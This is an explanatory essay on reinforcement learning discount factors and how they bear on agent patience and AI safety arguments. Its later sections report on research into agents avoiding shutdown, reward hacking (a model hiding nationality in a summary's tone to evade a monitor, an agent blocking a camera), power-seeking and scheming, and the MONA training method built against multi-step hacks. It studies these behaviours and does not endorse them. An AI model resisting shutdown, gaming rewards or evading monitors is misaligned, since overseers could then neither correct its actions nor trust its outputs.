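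A single reward function can even fit the same behaviour at every discount factor. Suppose an agent takes one action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Set the rewards for these actions to the logarithms of their probabilities, −0.105 and −2.303, and do the same in every other state. In this model (with the noise scaled to 1), the value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over its actions, which here is ln(0.9 + 0.1) = 0. Every other state also has value 0, because its action probabilities sum to 1. Each action's Q therefore equals its reward whatever γ is, and the model reproduces the observed probabilities exactly.

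Rawat and Rust credit John Rust (1994) and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002), among others, with showing that behaviour doesn't determine an agent's rewards, beliefs and discount factor without further restrictions. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed in 2020 that the discount factor can be identified if the agent's beliefs match the true transition probabilities and the rewards satisfy certain conditions.

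The problem is simplest when the observer knows the rewards. If the two-loop agent goes left and the observer knows that the rewards are 1 and 2, the observer can infer that γ is at most about 0.841. When the rewards are unknown, it helps to see the same agent in a changed environment, since reward functions that fit equally well in one environment often predict different behaviour in another. If the run in the detour example is changed to end in the middle state, an agent with the original rewards still goes directly to its reward of 1, but an agent with the shaped rewards should go to the middle state as quickly as possible and collect 990 without ever incurring the penalty of 1,000. In 2021, Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch studied how combining data from several environments reduces this kind of ambiguity.

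Changing the delay between rewards can reveal γ. Suppose an agent prefers an unknown late reward to an early reward of 1 if the delay is three steps, but not if it is four. A late reward of 2 with γ = 0.8 explains this, and so does a late reward of 1.035 with γ = 0.99. Halving the early reward would distinguish the two, because the agent would then wait at most 6 steps in the first case and 72 in the second.

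| Explanation | Longest wait, early reward 1 | Longest wait, early reward 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Late reward 2, γ = 0.8 | 3 steps | 6 steps |
| Late reward 1.035, γ = 0.99 | 3 steps | 72 steps |

The extra waiting time is roughly the half-life of the agent's discounting, whatever the late reward is worth. The observer must be sure that the new early reward is worth half as much to the agent as the original, but half the amount of money or food may be worth more than half. Offering a 50% chance of the original early reward avoids this problem if the agent is risk-neutral. If the agent believes it could lose the late reward while waiting, the experiment measures γ multiplied by the believed chance of keeping the reward for one more step.

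## Whether the training discount becomes the trained agent's own time preference

An observer can read the discount factor, say γ = 0.99, from the training code instead of inferring it from behaviour. But they can't tell from the code how the trained agent will choose between a small reward now and a larger one later in a situation that never came up in training.

It is easy to confuse the training discount, the horizon of the value function learned with it, and the agent's own time preference, if it has one. That time preference is how the trained policy trades earlier rewards against later ones, including in new situations.

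How closely a trained agent's time preference matches the training discount depends on the kind of agent. An agent that plans with a model of its environment discounts future rewards by γ each time it plans, so it applies the same discount in new situations. A Q-learning agent no longer needs γ after training, but it acts on value estimates that it learned with γ. With an actor-critic method such as PPO, designers can delete the critic after training, and the remaining policy network does not contain γ.

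### Many kinds of patience fit the same training

In the two-loop example, an agent trained at γ = 0.9 learns to go right, for a reward of 2 after four steps of delay instead of 1 immediately. Suppose we then offer it a new choice, between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after some other delay. Each of the rules below would have made it go right in training:

| Rule the agent might have learned | Longest delay it accepts for a doubled reward |
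|---|---|
| Discount by 0.9 per step | 6 steps |
| Discount by 0.99 per step | 68 steps |
| Discount by 0.999 per step | 692 steps |
| Take the larger reward, whatever the delay | no limit |
| Go right in state 0 | none (the rule doesn't cover the choice) |

All five rules earn the same return, so training with a discount factor of 0.9 does not favour the first over the others. Which one the agent learns depends on things like the network's structure, its starting parameters and what the agent learned before.

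The training discount has more influence on the agent's own time preference if training includes many different delays. Suppose an agent can take a reward now or twice the reward after 5, 6, 7 or 8 steps. If it learns to wait 5 or 6 steps but not 7 or 8, it has learned something close to γ = 0.9 for choices of that kind. It could still treat a delay of a thousand steps, or one measured in days, quite differently. Training a value network on targets discounted with γ = 0.9 also gives some reason to expect impatience in similar new states, but the network's estimates there are not guaranteed to be accurate.

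### Keeping options open

Some arguments about the safety of advanced AI use γ to describe what the agent wants. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available.

In a small example, an agent can either switch itself off permanently or enter a hall. From the hall it can move to one of two rooms, and it can stay in the hall or either room indefinitely. If a reward function makes switching off the best choice, swapping the rewards of the off state and the hall makes entering the hall best, because staying there now earns what being off earned before. Every reward function that favours switching off therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on, at every γ.

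The size of the majority can depend on γ. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently. With the value of staying on rescaled to a reward per step, it is (1 − γ) times the hall's reward plus γ times the highest reward among the hall and the rooms. The hall's reward averages 0.5, and the highest of three such rewards averages 0.75. The chance that the off state's reward is lower than a given number between 0 and 1 is just that number, so staying on is best with probability

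0.5(1 − γ) + 0.75γ = 0.5 + 0.25γ

| γ | Staying on is best, 2 rooms | Staying on is best, 98 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 94.1% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 98.5% |

Turner and colleagues' result about keeping options open covers every γ, but it requires symmetry conditions that are hard to satisfy. Their broader result about avoiding shutdown covers agents that maximize average reward, which they treat as the case γ = 1. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to stay alive. For discount factors close to 1, they conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

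They measure an agent's power as the reward per step it could obtain from the next step onwards, averaged over many possible reward functions. This measure can also change with γ. In one of their examples, an agent can stay in its current state or alternate between that state and a neighbouring one. Its power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 0.67 at γ = 0 to 0.58 at γ = 1 because the agent can visit the neighbouring state only every other step. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that optimal policies with a low γ may accumulate short-term power and Blackwell-optimal policies may accumulate long-term power.

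Turner and colleagues turn the discount factor into a preference when they represent a highly intelligent agent by a policy that is optimal for some reward function at γ. If γ was only an algorithmic device, the trained policy may be optimal at a different discount factor, or at none. The result about keeping options open holds even if the assumed γ is wrong, as long as the policy is optimal at some discount factor. But the percentages in the table depend on the assumed γ being right, as does the inference that an agent trained at a low γ will have no incentive to avoid being switched off.

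Counting reward functions has another problem: Pitis showed that we can describe the same optimal policy at any γ below 1 if we choose the rewards to match. In the example with two rooms, 62.5% of random reward functions favour staying on at γ = 0.5 and 74.8% at γ = 0.99, but an agent that stays on can be described with either γ. The percentages differ because they rest on different assumptions about which goals are likely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection, that we learn little about how an agent will behave from knowing what happens under most rearrangements of its values. Turner and colleagues accept that designers don't pick rewards at random, but they think it may be hard to find rewards that avoid the problem.

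### What a patient agent would pay to stay on

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent has preferences over uncertain futures and plans by working backwards from the end. Such an agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and presses the button itself if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed.

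Thornley also proved that a more patient agent will give up more reward to influence its shutdown button. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step from the next step onwards if it stays on, and nothing if someone shuts it down. Staying on is worth γ/(1 − γ). To prevent a certain shutdown, the agent would give up an immediate reward of up to 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99.

Here patience has to be a property of the trained agent, because the agent itself weighs the reward it would give up to prevent shutdown against its future reward. If γ is only an algorithmic device, we can't tell from the training code how much the agent would give up. An agent trained at 0.9 might give up far more than 9 units of reward, or none at all. The basic theorem still holds because it doesn't involve discounting. Even an impatient agent will prevent shutdown if it prefers to stay on and can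 do so without sacrificing any reward, so a low γ would at best limit how much it gives up.

### Short horizons as a safety measure

If patience makes an agent harder to control, designers might try to build agents that look only one step ahead, which researchers call myopic. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method of this kind to prevent reward hacking, where an agent gets a high reward in a way its designer would not want. The method targets hacks that take several steps, in which an early action makes it easier to collect undeserved reward later.

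MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) updates each action using only the reward for that action, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. An overseer predicts how much the action will help later and includes this prediction in the immediate reward. The overseer must make this prediction before seeing the action's results. The agent can therefore learn to carry out long plans, as long as the overseer can recognize how each step helps.

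In one experiment, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It gets one reward for correct and valid tests and another for a program that passes them. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1, but the program then earns 1 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, giving 2 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so it pushes the model towards easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's reward, which is 1 in both cases, so it favours neither kind of test.

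Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for both methods in three environments:

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program | Easy tests; high measured reward but poor programs | Lower measured reward but better programs on separate, high-quality tests |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hides the nationality in the wording of the summary | Nationality has no effect; about the best score possible without it |
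| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes | Pushes in one box |

In the loan task's data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to describe the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and then based its decision on the tone. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in the application, this model's performance dropped sharply, while the model trained with MONA did about as well as before.

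Whether the method works depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision. The hidden signals returned, even though the algorithm still optimized only the immediate reward, because that reward now included the result of the later step, as it does in Pitis's description of an optimal policy at γ = 0.

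Farquhar and colleagues treat γ as a preference when they say that myopic training makes an agent indifferent to what it achieves at later steps. But they put words such as "care" in quotation marks, and elsewhere they say only that MONA removes reinforcement learning's incentive for multi-step reward hacking and doesn't guarantee that the trained policy avoids it. This narrower claim holds even if γ is an algorithmic device, because it concerns only which actions the updates reinforce. Indifference in new situations would need separate evidence. A language model may also have picked up long-range plans from text before reinforcement learning began.

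MONA cannot prevent hacks that take a single step, and it can rule out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues propose it for future systems whose behaviour people cannot reliably check, and don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

### A low discount factor in brain imaging

Lower discount factors may already discourage reward hacking by accident. In *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023), Théberge, Descoteaux and colleagues trained agents to trace nerve fibres through brain scans. The agent moves through the white matter in small steps and gets a reward at each step for following the local fibre direction smoothly. A path should end at the grey matter, but longer paths collect more reward, so an agent may turn around and loop through the white matter instead.

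The agent loses some reward at first if it turns around, because it no longer follows the fibres. Suppose it can finish now for a last reward of 1, or turn around, get nothing for three steps and then earn 1 per step for twenty steps. Turning around is worth 17.7 at γ = 0.99, 3.9 at γ = 0.85 and 0.25 at γ = 0.5. With these numbers, finishing is better only if γ is below about 0.68. The threshold would be higher if the agent lost more reward by turning around.

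Théberge and colleagues chose γ by searching for the settings that produced the highest rate of valid connections. For most agents, the search selected values between 0.5 and 0.85, well below the usual 0.9 to 0.99. They suggest that a low γ may have made looping unattractive, but they didn't test this explanation. An earlier paper on the same system found that higher discount factors generally worked better, but it used a different search method and tested no values below 0.85.

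If the explanation is right, γ changed the agents' behaviour without reflecting anyone's impatience. The designers wanted accurate fibres, and a low γ partly offset a reward that encouraged long paths. An observer could not tell from the agents' behaviour whether they discount later rewards in general or have only learned not to turn around in white matter.

### Far-sighted behaviour after short-sighted training

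An agent can also act for later gain when its training discount is 0. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. These are the rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that discounts by γ should therefore cooperate only if γ is above 0.5. Simple policy gradient learners with γ = 0 did learn to defect.

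The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a common way to tune learning settings. This method runs several learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. A learner that has been cooperating has a higher reward when the learners are compared, so the method tends to copy it. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often ended up cooperating, although each still used γ = 0.

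One reason is that the outer loop compares results over more than one step. But cooperation also appeared when the outer loop compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous move, so cooperation coincides with high rewards even if the outer loop doesn't add up rewards over time.

The same effect appeared in Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop. The learner kept one value estimate for each action and did not see its previous move. It mostly repeated its moves, so it usually defected after defecting, for a reward of −0.5, and cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0. This can make cooperation look as good as defection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. An observer who assumed optimal play would conclude that γ was above 0.5, although it was 0.

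Krueger and colleagues mostly prevented this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that another learner benefited from each cooperative move. But with ten learners and comparisons after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training improved click prediction but also changed users' interests and the mix of users more than ordinary training did. Moving learners between copies did not prevent these changes.

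These deliberately simple experiments show that the whole training process can reward an agent over a longer period than the γ in the inner algorithm implies, though they don't show how often this happens in practice. A company adds its own outer loop if it regularly keeps whichever version of a model has earned the most over the past month.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses "incentivized episode" for the period over which training pushes a model to improve its results, which may differ from what the programmers call an episode. Carlsmith then considers models with goals that extend beyond the incentivized episode. A model might acquire such a goal for reasons unrelated to its performance in training, or training might produce the goal because having it motivates the model to score well now in order to gain something later.

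Carlsmith argues for both as possibilities, not as experimental findings. Either could occur under any training discount, because giving later consequences no weight does not penalize a model for pursuing them. A model that does well within the episode for the sake of a distant goal can earn just as much reward as one that has no goals beyond the episode. In Krueger and colleagues' game, by contrast, cooperation arose because the training process itself rewarded long-term behaviour.

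### Time preferences in language models

Researchers have begun to measure how language models trade the present against the future, usually by asking them questions from experiments on people. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the later amount that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale, although the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

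A model that applied one training discount to every choice would produce an exponential curve. The hyperbolic curve is therefore evidence that the training discount did not transfer directly, and imitation of human writing seems a more likely source. *Utility Engineering* concludes from the hyperbolic shape that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but a hyperbolic curve can also give the future little weight. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.2 per month gives a reward five years away a weight of 0.08, while exponential discounting at 0.99 per month gives it 0.55.

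The answers may also depend heavily on the prompt. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 models to choose between small sums paid at different dates. Each model read a list of eight choices and named the first at which it would take the later payment, from which the researchers calculated a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. They then repeated the test after telling the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented.

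Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini came close to the largest possible shift of 0.33. Both also favoured later payments when told to act as a finance minister and earlier ones when told to imagine a national disaster. GPT-4o tended to become less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the same question varied widely. So one sentence in the prompt can greatly change some models' apparent discount factor without any change in their training, and a single discount factor describes other models' answers poorly.

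*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found a similar lack of consistency. It varied the delays and the amounts, with later rewards of around $25, $55 and $85 in one set of questions. A consistent discounter should choose the later reward more often when it is larger or comes sooner. Most of the models did not, including several that reason before answering. *EconEvals* (2025) reports two scores alongside its measure of patience, one for whether a model can handle a closely related task with a single clear objective and one for whether its choices are consistent.

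In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that the language models they tested discounted future rewards much less steeply than people do. They used a standard questionnaire that estimates a hyperbolic discount rate k, typically per day. For people, k was about 0.013, which halves a reward's value after 77 days. For the models, k was below 0.005, so halving takes more than 200 days. Step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient.

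A second test suggests that some of this patience may be due to poor reasoning. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and in some questions they set a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, still chose the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time, mainly depending on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time.

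Qwen3-4B's apparent patience can also change without retraining. Adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the activity in one layer of the network raised the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4, and the same method could push answers towards the short term. The measured preference therefore depends on the network's internal state as well as its training.

Questions about money are an imperfect measure of time preference. A person who can earn interest should want more than $1,000 next year in exchange for $1,000 today, even if they aren't impatient. A model that gives sensible financial advice would answer the same way. The questions also concern months and years, while the discount factor in the model's reinforcement learning, often 1, applies to tokens within a single response.

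*Utility Engineering*, Mazyaki and colleagues, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues all tested finished models, so their results cannot show what a different training discount would have done. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with different discount factors, on tasks where all of those factors lead to the same best policy, and then giving the copies new choices between earlier and later rewards. If the copies trained at a lower γ were consistently less patient, the training discount would have become part of how they choose.
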